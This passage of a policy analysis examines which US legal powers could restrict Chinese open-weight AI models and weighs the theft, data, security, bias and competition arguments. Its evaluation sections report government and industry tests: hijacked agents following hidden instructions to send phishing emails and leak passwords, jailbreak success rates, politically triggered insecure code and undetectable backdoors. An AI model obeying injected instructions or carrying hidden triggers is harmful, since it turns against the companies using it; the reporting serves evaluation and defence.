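BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List if an interagency committee finds that the company's activities threaten national security or foreign policy. The listing binds anyone who supplies the company with items subject to the EAR. The insurer only receives something from Moonshot, so it would not need a license even if Moonshot were on the list.

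BIS listed Zhipu, the developer now called Z.AI, in January 2025, but the company kept publishing open-weight models and Americans could still download them. On November 24, 2026, the Commerce Department listed an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies linked to Megaspeed. Exporters now need a license to send them AI chips and other controlled technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The listing does not affect copies of Alibaba's Qwen models in American offices.

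A listing would matter more to people who use a Chinese developer's own API. Even ordinary American source code is subject to the EAR if it is unpublished. If BIS listed Moonshot and required a license for all items subject to the EAR, a programmer who pasted her employer's unpublished code into Moonshot's service would be exporting it to a listed company without a license. Asking the service for a recipe would still be allowed, but most large employers would probably block the service instead of checking every prompt.

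Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) says a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". That overstates the legal effect on downloads, though cautious companies might well stop using a listed developer's models anyway. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

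### A foreign direct product rule for models

Most leading Chinese developers have used American chips, so BIS could try to claim authority over the models they trained on those chips. The diffusion rule claimed such authority only over closed-weight models, as *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) notes.

BIS would therefore have to write a new rule and make an exception to the EAR's exclusion of published technology, as it did for files used to make guns. Kimi's weights would then be subject to the EAR wherever they were.

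This still would not stop the insurer, because sending weights from Beijing to Ohio is not a reexport and running them in Ohio is not an export. The insurer would need a license only to send a copy abroad, for example to its London office. The American website would be affected more, since letting a visitor in France download the file would be an export, but it could block foreign visitors and continue serving Americans. A rule meant to keep Chinese models out of the United States would therefore mostly restrict Americans from sending them to other countries.

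### The ban on dealing in items tied to a violation

General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids people to buy, store, use, finance or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. BIS relied on this prohibition in its 2025 guidance on Huawei's chips, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains.

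If Moonshot had trained Kimi on smuggled Nvidia chips, the chips would be items tied to a violation, and anyone who knowingly bought or serviced them would break the rule. But the insurer has the weights, not the chips, and the weights of a published model are not subject to the EAR, even if the model was trained on smuggled chips.

BIS could try to close this gap by combining the prohibition with a new foreign direct product rule and an exception for published weights. The weights themselves would then be an item. BIS would still have to show that someone had exported, reexported or transferred them, and a download straight from Beijing to Ohio may not involve any of these. It would also have to prove that the insurer knew about the smuggling. Weights contain no record of the chips that produced them, so unless BIS had published a finding about the model, the insurer could truthfully deny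 knowing.

The argument is stronger for API access. If an American pays to run a model on servers that he knows contain smuggled chips, BIS might count that as using the chips. Few customers would know that the chips were smuggled.

### Commerce's power over foreign information technology

A different Commerce power fits the problem much better. Under a 2019 executive order and part 791 of its regulations (15 CFR part 791), the department can prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using information technology. Two conditions must hold:

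- A company that designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary. The list of adversaries includes China.
- The transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, for example to critical infrastructure or national security.

Any company based in Beijing meets the first condition because it is under Chinese jurisdiction, even if the state owns none of it. The Commerce Department can investigate one supplier or write a rule for a whole class of products, and its power over "use" could cover the insurer directly.

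Commerce has used part 791 in both ways. In June 2024 it barred Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans, and from late September it also barred updates. People who already had the software could keep using it without penalty. This worked because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded copy of Kimi keeps working just as well without them, so a ban on supplying the model would have much less effect on existing users.

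In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule that bars the import and sale of connected vehicles with certain Chinese or Russian software from model year 2027, and with certain hardware from model year 2030. Manufacturers and importers have to certify that they comply, so they are the ones who must trace their suppliers. Commerce could ask AI vendors for similar declarations.

However, the vehicle rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own purposes and kept the changes private. An AI rule with the same exemption would allow an unmodified copy of Kimi but might restrict the insurer's version and Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built from Kimi. This distinction would be odd, because private fine-tuning does not make a hidden flaw in the original weights more dangerous. The exemption makes more sense for ordinary code, which outsiders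 can read and check.

Axios reports that Commerce circulated draft rules targeting Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025. The rules would have used the department's authority over domestic supply chains, which probably means Part 791. Administration officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped the rules.

If Commerce tried again, it would have to show that the weights pose a risk even when they are on American computers. The insurer's data never leaves Ohio, so Commerce would need to rely on hidden flaws or insecure code. Its strongest case would be for a narrow rule, such as one barring Chinese models from the systems that run power grids, where a single failure could do great harm.

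### Emergency sanctions

Part 791 is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which the president can also use directly. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can freeze a foreign company's property and prohibit Americans from doing business with it.

If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot this way, Americans could not pay the company or sign contracts with it. They probably could not use its API, even for free, because sanctions normally forbid receiving services. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, and the Treasury can impose civil penalties for accidental violations.

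It is much less clear whether the insurer would violate the sanctions by downloading Kimi from an American website. The law exempts the import and export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. Congress gave examples such as publications, films, compact disks and artworks. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about model weights:

- Weights are a file of numbers that contains a great deal of information drawn from text, and Congress wrote the exemption to cover new media.
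- People do not read or watch weights. They run them to get work done, which makes weights more like software, and the Treasury has long kept much software outside the exemption.

The Treasury also holds that the exemption covers only material that already exists at the time of the transaction. A finished file of weights meets this condition, but an API's answers do not, because the model generates them on request. If courts accepted both points, the exemption would protect downloads of Kimi but not the use of Moonshot's own service, which would at least match the difference in privacy risk between the two.

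In 2020 Commerce used the emergency law to restrict TikTok, and two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because they would have interfered with the exchange of informational materials, which the law exempts. A part 791 rule would face the same objection because it would rest on the same law. Commerce could reply that it was regulating what companies install in sensitive systems, not what information they import. That reply would be more convincing for a rule covering power grids than for one covering every business in the country.

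The emergency law also requires a foreign interest in the property involved. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction some of the software behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency. The court held that the software was not anyone's property because nobody could own, change or disable it. The insurer could make a similar argument about weights that Moonshot can no longer recall. But developers usually release weights under a license, and a developer that can still enforce the license may have a legal interest in the copies.

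### The 2022 trade-secret act

A president who sanctions a company under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act must choose at least five measures from a list that includes freezing the company's property, adding it to the Entity List and barring it from federal contracts.

The act targets foreigners who steal trade secrets or benefit from the theft. It does not make the resulting product illegal or let the president sanction an American insurer for benefiting. Freezing Moonshot's property would raise the same questions about downloads as other emergency sanctions. Distillation also may not count as trade-secret theft.

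### The law used against TikTok

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. It bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing or updating certain apps controlled from China or another foreign adversary, unless the owner sells them. The law names TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, and the president can add other companies after public notice and a report to Congress.

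He can add only companies whose websites or apps have had more than a million monthly users, let people create accounts, and let users see content made by other users. The DeepSeek app has plenty of users, but most of them talk only to the chatbot and don't see what others have made. Kimi's weights have no accounts or monthly users, so the insurer's copy is well outside the definition.

The law's method is more useful than its definition. It puts the burden on a small number of American distributors rather than individual users. Congress could write a similar law for websites that offer Chinese model weights and cloud companies that run them.

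### Import bans from the trade commission

Under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the US International Trade Commission can stop the import of articles involved in unfair competition. An American company starts the process by filing a complaint. If Anthropic could prove that Moonshot had stolen trade secrets and harmed a domestic industry, the commission could order customs officers to keep the resulting products out. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2011 that the commission has this power even when the theft took place in China.

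The word "articles" limits the commission's power. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a company's affiliate in Pakistan had made digital models of patients' teeth and sent the files to Texas, where the company used them to print dental aligners. The same appeals court ruled that articles are material things, so the commission had no power over the transmissions.

The insurer's download is also a transmission, so the commission could not block it, though it could block a hard drive with Kimi on it or a Chinese robot that came with the model installed. Congress could add digital data to the statute, but customs officers would still have no practical way to inspect the country's downloads.

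### First Amendment limits

A new statute could avoid most of these difficulties, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Moonshot has little protection because it is a foreign company operating abroad, but the insurer and the American website have rights, including the right to receive information from other countries. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

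Courts have extended some of this protection to software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another court ruled a year later that the government can regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses. Weights are a harder case than source code because people can't learn much by reading them. But researchers publish and study them, and a model produces text that people read, so a court might well give weights some protection.

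How much protection the First Amendment would give would depend heavily on the government's reason for the ban. If the reason has nothing to do with ideas, the government has to show that the ban serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law under this kind of test, relying on the danger that China could collect data about 170 million American users. That danger doesn't arise when a company runs Kimi on its own computers.

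A ban based on the views in a model's output would face a much stricter test. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that the State Department has complained that Chinese models advance Beijing's narratives and censor dissent. That complaint would be a weak basis for a ban in court, and evidence of hidden flaws would be a safer one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that an outright ban could run into First Amendment protections because the models are freely available online.

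### Copies that people already have

Any ban would also come after people had copied the files. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single drive and takes a little over three hours to download at one gigabit per second. The government could make American websites remove the model, but it would not know who already had it. Compressing or slightly altering a copy would also change its digital fingerprint. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce for this reason.

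A ban could still have a large effect on businesses. An insurer, for example, has auditors, a legal department and employees who might report it, and few companies would risk prosecution to use a cheaper model. Cloud providers and software vendors are even easier to find. A hobbyist who has downloaded the weights would be very hard to catch but poses little threat to critical infrastructure.

### Plans to restrict corporate use

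The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived several plans that the administration had dropped. According to Axios, officials had considered using the Entity List, the supply-chain rule, an official security warning and an executive order on hosting in 2025. The order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Since nobody can currently prove that a large model has no hidden flaws, most cloud companies would probably have treated the order as a ban.

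Axios based this account mostly on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor Commerce responded to its questions. The sources disagreed about what would happen next. Some saw growing momentum for a ban, while another described a campaign to publicize security problems and promote American open models. *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials might designate the models a supply-chain risk, which would limit their use by companies that do business with the government.

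Restricting contractors' use of Chinese models avoids most of the legal problems, because the government has wide freedom to set conditions for its own suppliers. Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the Commerce Department on July 29 to support a ban on all contractor use of these models. He pointed out that defense companies use Cursor's tools to write military software, and cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security considered procurement rules more workable than a general ban.

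Procurement rules can affect far more than government work. A software company that uses a Chinese model in a product it sells to both the Pentagon and private hospitals would have to maintain two versions or drop the model for everyone, and dropping it is often cheaper. In October, experts quoted in *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (The Star, 2026) expected the federal ban on DeepSeek to influence private companies in this way. But these rules would not affect the Ohio insurer if it had no federal contracts.

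Congress has also applied pressure. In April two House committees opened an investigation into the use of Chinese models, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Airbnb replied that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the few Chinese models it used through approved American providers.

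Opponents think the plans would benefit the largest American developers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter on July 24 against broad restrictions. Nvidia and Microsoft have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run them and Microsoft hosts them. Remler raised the concern that restrictions could hurt startups that depend on these models.

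In August the White House adopted a voluntary system for reviewing closed models before release. The system did not cover released open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the question of Chinese open models "far from resolved". As of early December 2026, the administration had not publicly adopted any of the 2025 plans.

### Bills on Chinese AI

The broadest bill is Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China, beginning 180 days after enactment. Its definition of technology includes chips, memory and hard drives made for AI, so the ban would affect much more than models.

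TechInformed (2025) interprets the bill as a ban on downloading DeepSeek-R1, with up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $100 million for companies. This interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because the bill does not define "importation" and a defendant could cite *ClearCorrect* to argue that a download is not an import. The $100 million fine is in a different part of the bill, which forbids Americans to conduct AI research in China or with Chinese institutions. Importers would instead face the ordinary penalties for export violations, which include up to 20 years in prison for willful conduct.

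The bill would also miss some of what its supporters probably want to stop. It bans importing a model but not using one, so the insurer could keep a copy it downloaded before the deadline. The ban also depends on where the developer did the work, so a Chinese company could still release models it developed at a laboratory in Singapore. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warn in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could damage American technical dominance instead of protecting it.

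Other bills are narrower. Senator Bill Cassidy's S. 1638 would stop contractors from using certain Chinese AI applications in federal work. H.R. 1122, from Representative Mark Green, mainly concerns exports but would also let the president block some transactions involving Chinese property. According to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*, the No Adversarial AI Act would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. It would not restrict private users. A bill that Cotton supported in May 2026 would ban the sale of Chinese technology that poses an unacceptable risk, according to New Kerala. The examples were robots and brain-monitoring headsets. A free download might not count as a sale under the bill.

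None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. On August 3, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the Hawley, Cassidy and Green bills as introduced, with no vote in either house. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows that the Senate sent Hawley's bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it. Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

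### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds | Effect on a downloaded open model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Finding that a foreign company threatens US interests | Its suppliers | None | Restricts supplies to the company, not use of its products |
| Foreign direct product rule | Training on specified US chips | Exporters and reexporters | Restricts sending copies abroad | Does not cover use in the US, and published weights are exempt |
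| General Prohibition Ten | Knowledge of an export violation | Anyone dealing in the item | None under current rules | Covers the smuggled chip, not the model |
| Part 791 | Adversary link and undue or unacceptable risk | Suppliers and users in the US | Could ban installation and use | Needs evidence of risk, and the informational-materials exemption may apply |
| Emergency sanctions | Declared national emergency | People in the US and Americans abroad | Uncertain | Informational-materials exemption |
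| 2022 trade-secret act | Significant theft of trade secrets | People dealing with the sanctioned company | Uncertain | Distillation may not count as theft |
| 2024 TikTok law | Adversary control and a presidential finding | App stores and hosting companies | None | Covers apps on which users share content |
| Trade-commission ban | Unfair competition in imported articles | Importers | None, unless it arrives on a physical device | Downloads are not "articles" |
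| Procurement rules | A federal contract | Contractors | Can ban use in contract work | Do not bind companies without federal contracts |
| New statute | An act of Congress | Whomever Congress chooses | Could ban downloading, hosting or use | First Amendment, and copies that people already have |

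## Whether the theft argument justifies restricting Chinese models

If the government finds a legal power that covers private use of Chinese models, it still needs a good reason to use it. Supporters of restrictions give four:

1. The developers profit from work they copied from American models.
2. The models send Americans' data to China.
3. The models may contain hidden flaws or political bias.
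4. The spread of cheap Chinese models weakens American suppliers.

Politicians often give all four together, but each supports a different restriction. The table shows what a ban on use would do for two American companies. One sends its prompts to Moonshot's service in China, and the other is the Ohio insurer that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers.

| Reason for a ban | Model hosted in China | Weights on an American server |
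|---|---|---|
| Copied American work | Costs the developer a paying customer | Costs the developer little or nothing |
| Data sent to China | Stops it | Has nothing to stop |
| Hidden flaws or bias | Helps if the replacement is safer | Helps if the replacement is safer |
| Harm to American suppliers | May send the customer to an American model | The same, but an American host may lose business |

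### Copying, and the use of a copy

Limits on access, such as customer checks or licenses for API access, make copying harder, because a company has to collect an American model's answers before it can train on them. A ban on use comes after the copying, so Moonshot would still have the answers it collected and the model it trained on them. If the Ohio insurer stopped using Kimi, Moonshot would lose no revenue, because the insurer never paid it. Even companies that pay for open models often pay a cloud provider instead of the developer. *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), concludes that the model companies are not the ones making money from American demand for Chinese open models.

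The theft argument also gives no reason to ban a Chinese model whose developer never distilled an American one, and it applies equally to an American startup that distilled Claude without permission. Existing bans do not correspond to the amount of copying either. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges it counted to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek is the company named in federal bans.

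### Whether a ban would deter copying

Supporters of a ban can reply that it would deter future copying by denying the copier its reward. US trade law already works this way when it keeps out goods made with stolen trade secrets. Excluding the goods makes theft less profitable, even though it does not return the secrets.

Suppose that copying costs a company *c*, including any penalties it expects, and brings in extra profit *a* from American customers and *r* from everyone else. The company gains from copying if *a* + *r* is greater than *c*. A ban removes *a*, so it changes the decision only if

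**r < c < a + r**

A ban would deter copying only if copying were unprofitable without American customers. That seems unlikely, because copying is cheap. By the earlier estimate, all the answers in the exchanges that Anthropic counted would cost about $240,000. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the 2025 revenue of Z.ai, another of the accused companies, at $105 million. If a third of that came from Americans (an invented share), a ban would leave $70 million. If copying raised the remaining revenue by just 1%, it would bring in $700,000. Not all of that would be profit, and the company would also have to pay for false accounts and engineers, but it is nearly three times the cost of the data.

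The reply is stronger if the reward is something other than sales, such as a higher share price. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion that July, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. Investors were paying for future growth, and losing access to American customers might lower the share price much more than the lost sales alone would. But BIS had put the company on the Entity List a year before it went public, and investors bought the shares anyway.

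To deter copying, a penalty must also be one that a company can avoid by not copying. A ban on every Chinese model would punish developers whether or not they copied, so it would give them no reason to stop. A ban that named a company, relied on published evidence and ended when the copying ended would deter copying much better. But it would be harder to impose, because the White House has not published its evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude to build Kimi K3.

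The government can also penalize copiers without restricting American users. On October 19, 2026, the Treasury announced sanctions under the 2022 trade-secret act in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the sanctions cover four investment entities and the startup founded by former Google engineer Linwei Ding. The venture capital firm MiraclePlus had given the startup seed money for a stake. Sanctioning investors affects the people who expected to profit from the theft. However, Ding stole documents, and the act may not cover distillation.

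### Data and hosting

The concern about data justifies restricting Chinese-hosted services, but not downloaded models. A rule requiring companies to run Chinese models on American servers would address this concern with much less disruption than a ban, because companies could keep using the models.

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser, could still send data out of an American office if someone had trained it to do so or tricked it. A company can reduce this risk by blocking the agent's connections to unknown addresses. Whether the risk is greater with Chinese models depends on how secure they are.

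### Government tests of Chinese models

Most of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI has a stake in the results. When it published its first results on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But it has also published results that favor Chinese models.

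NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results apply to a company that hosts the models itself.

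The DeepSeek models did badly in two security tests. The first tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents using leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords in a simulated environment. The second tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

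The hijacking result is harder to interpret because NIST's summary gives only a ratio. If attacks succeed against American models 1% of the time, a rate 12 times as high is 12%. If they succeed 5% of the time, it is 60%, and few companies could safely use the agent.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI gave agents a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and tried four malicious tasks in each. It started with 31 publicly known attacks, then ran a separate trial using whichever worked best against each model. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that generates new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

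Its safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in greater detail than the American models did.

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's security and safeguards, it ran the American models with their developers' extra filters and the Chinese models without any, which gave the American models an advantage. This comparison is realistic, because a company would receive each product that way. But a company that hosts GLM-5.2 can add its own filters, and the results do not show how the models would compare with equal protection.

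Hijacking endangers the company that uses a model, while weak safeguards mostly endanger other people. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts. A criminal could use Kimi K3 this way but would also ignore a ban, so stopping the Ohio insurer from sorting claims with the model would not make anyone's network safer.

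### Political bias

CAISI also found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a later evaluation, CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the party's talking points about 26% of the time when questioned in Chinese and 7% of the time in English.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models complied with requests involving political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests but 18% of those critical of China. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for requests critical of China than for benign ones. Ten models showed a drop of less than 10 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests critical of China.

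Some of this censorship depends on where the model runs. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. Those blocks can account for at most 27.5 points of the 64-point drop, so more than 36 points would remain without them. An American host could avoid Moonshot's filter, but probably not all of the bias.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a larger effect of hosting when it compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On politically sensitive American subjects, both versions of R1 gave answers similar to the other models'.

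The bias may remain in the weights even when an American company hosts the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 have a pattern of internal activity linked to Chinese government positions. Amazon's copy may have had different instructions or settings that kept the bias from showing.

Bias of this kind matters a great deal for a news service or a school, but much less for an insurer sorting hail damage claims, unless political subjects affect the quality of unrelated work.

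### Insecure code

The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether they do. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks given to DeepSeek-R1 and other models, including two Western open models. The researchers added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location, in 121 combinations. They sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and used another AI model to grade the code.

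Without the added details, 19% of R1's answers had security flaws. Lawfare gives 16% for one of the Western models, so R1 was not much worse. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%.

The Tibet figure comes from a small sample. Each combination produced 250 answers (50 tasks sent five times), so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers, about 20 more than a 19% rate would give. Chance alone could produce a gap that large in a few of 121 combinations. However, CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code for several related subjects, including Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and chance is a poor explanation for that pattern. The grading model was also imperfect, matching a human expert's judgment on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

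R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without DeepSeek's app or API, so the refusals came from the model itself.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. More plausibly, DeepSeek trained it to follow the party line, and this led R1 to associate certain groups with bad behavior in general. This would still be a defect that a customer could easily miss, but it would not be sabotage.

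The researchers found the same bias, often stronger, in R1-Distill-Llama-70B. It seems to have spread through R1's answers to a model that started from Meta's weights, so a ban based on the starting model would not cover this model.

### Backdoors

A deliberate backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone trains into a model and can trigger later, for example with a particular phrase. None of the tests described here found one in a Chinese model, but most would probably have missed it. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that testers who can only send prompts and read answers are unlikely to find even basic backdoors, because they would have to guess the trigger. Testers who can examine the weights often do better, though an attacker could design a backdoor to evade them too.

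Methods for examining weights are improving. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that looks for hidden behaviors in a model's internal activity, without making the model produce harmful text. The method detected a signal resembling censorship in several released models, including Chinese ones. But the paper warns that a model that passes the test may still have a backdoor.

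The risk of a backdoor is the best reason for a narrow ban on Chinese models in power grids and weapons, since operators can't rule one out. The case is weaker for ordinary businesses. Anyone can examine an open model's weights, while customers of a closed American model have to trust its developer. Chinese law and the government's power over companies make a Chinese developer less trustworthy, but the tests do not show that any developer has abused that trust.

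The results also vary too much between developers to support a single rule for all Chinese models. DeepSeek's 2025 models were easy to hijack, but GLM-5.2 withstood every public attack. A buyer worried about hijacking would do better to require a minimum score on a test like CAISI's, wherever the model came from.

### Competition with American suppliers

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares free Chinese models to cheap imports. Chip controls limit what Nvidia can sell to China but do nothing to protect American model developers from Chinese competition in the US market.

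A ban would help those developers wherever the Chinese models run, since at least some customers would switch to American models. This is an ordinary argument for protecting an industry, and it does not depend on theft or security. OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same competition if Chinese companies had built their models entirely with their own data. Supporters of this argument should have to show that the benefit to American developers exceeds the cost to their customers.

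A domestic ban would not affect competition in other countries, where American developers also want to sell. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), citing Reuters, reports the White House is drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese sides. Such pressure might limit the spread of Chinese models more than a ban would, but a foreign government would want a good alternative at a similar price.

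### How many American companies use Chinese models

Estimates of adoption differ widely depending on whether they measure spending or tokens. In a 2026 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, nearly 400 managers responsible for AI at American companies reported their spending. 凤凰网 reports that 89% of their spending on open models went to Chinese ones, with 61% going to Kimi. But open models received only 4% of all spending on models, so the Chinese share of the total was about 3.6%.

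The share of tokens is much higher on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), a summary of a CNBC report, says that Chinese models had supplied more than 30% of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter every week since early February. The share peaked at 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

Both figures can be right because Chinese models cost less per token and OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices. Neither fully counts companies like the Ohio insurer, which downloaded its model for free. The survey's 3.6% is a better guide to the money at stake, while the OpenRouter figures show that price-conscious developers would notice a ban immediately.

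### What companies save, and what they would switch to

An analyst at OpenRouter told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Lindy, a 25-person startup in San Francisco, had been paying more each month for Claude than for its entire staff. In June it switched to DeepSeek-V4 and cut the cost of running its models by about 95%. Lindy said the success rate stayed the same and responses became slightly slower. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and reduced its AI spending by nearly half.

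These savings overstate the cost of a ban, because both companies had been using expensive American models. A company that lost access to DeepSeek could switch to a cheaper American model of similar ability instead of going back to the most expensive Claude. Some of these cheaper models cost about the same as the Chinese ones.

CAISI has made this comparison twice. In 2025 it found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). By the spring of 2026 DeepSeek compared better on cost. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and a comparable price. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

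The prices, in dollars per million tokens, show why the answer depends on the task. "Cached" input is text that the model has recently processed, such as a long document that a user asks several questions about.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

Suppose a company's job uses 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. If none of the input is cached, the job costs $20.88 with DeepSeek and $12.00 with GPT-5.4 mini. If 9 million of the input tokens are cached, it costs $5.35 with DeepSeek and $5.93 with GPT-5.4 mini. By switching from DeepSeek to GPT-5.4 mini, the company would save money in the first case and pay about 11% more in the second, assuming both models need the same number of tokens.

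A company that needs a stronger model has fewer cheap options. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites an estimate that GLM-5.2 offers coding abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. CAISI's tests support only part of this estimate. On its private software test, which developers could not train for, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 saves the company money on routine work but may give worse results on harder jobs.

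Companies that want to run a model on their own computers would lose the most. They can't use closed models instead, and the American open models in CAISI's tests were weaker at some kinds of work. In late 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss solved 43% of the problems in a standard test of software repair and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56%, though gpt-oss did better on one of the two hacking tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it came out in June 2026. An executive at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, told CNBC that users who want to control costs or own their AI systems may have to choose Chinese models.

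A ban could therefore do Lindy very little harm if a small American model does its work well, but a hospital that runs GLM-5.2 privately to protect patient records might have no equally good replacement.

### China's response

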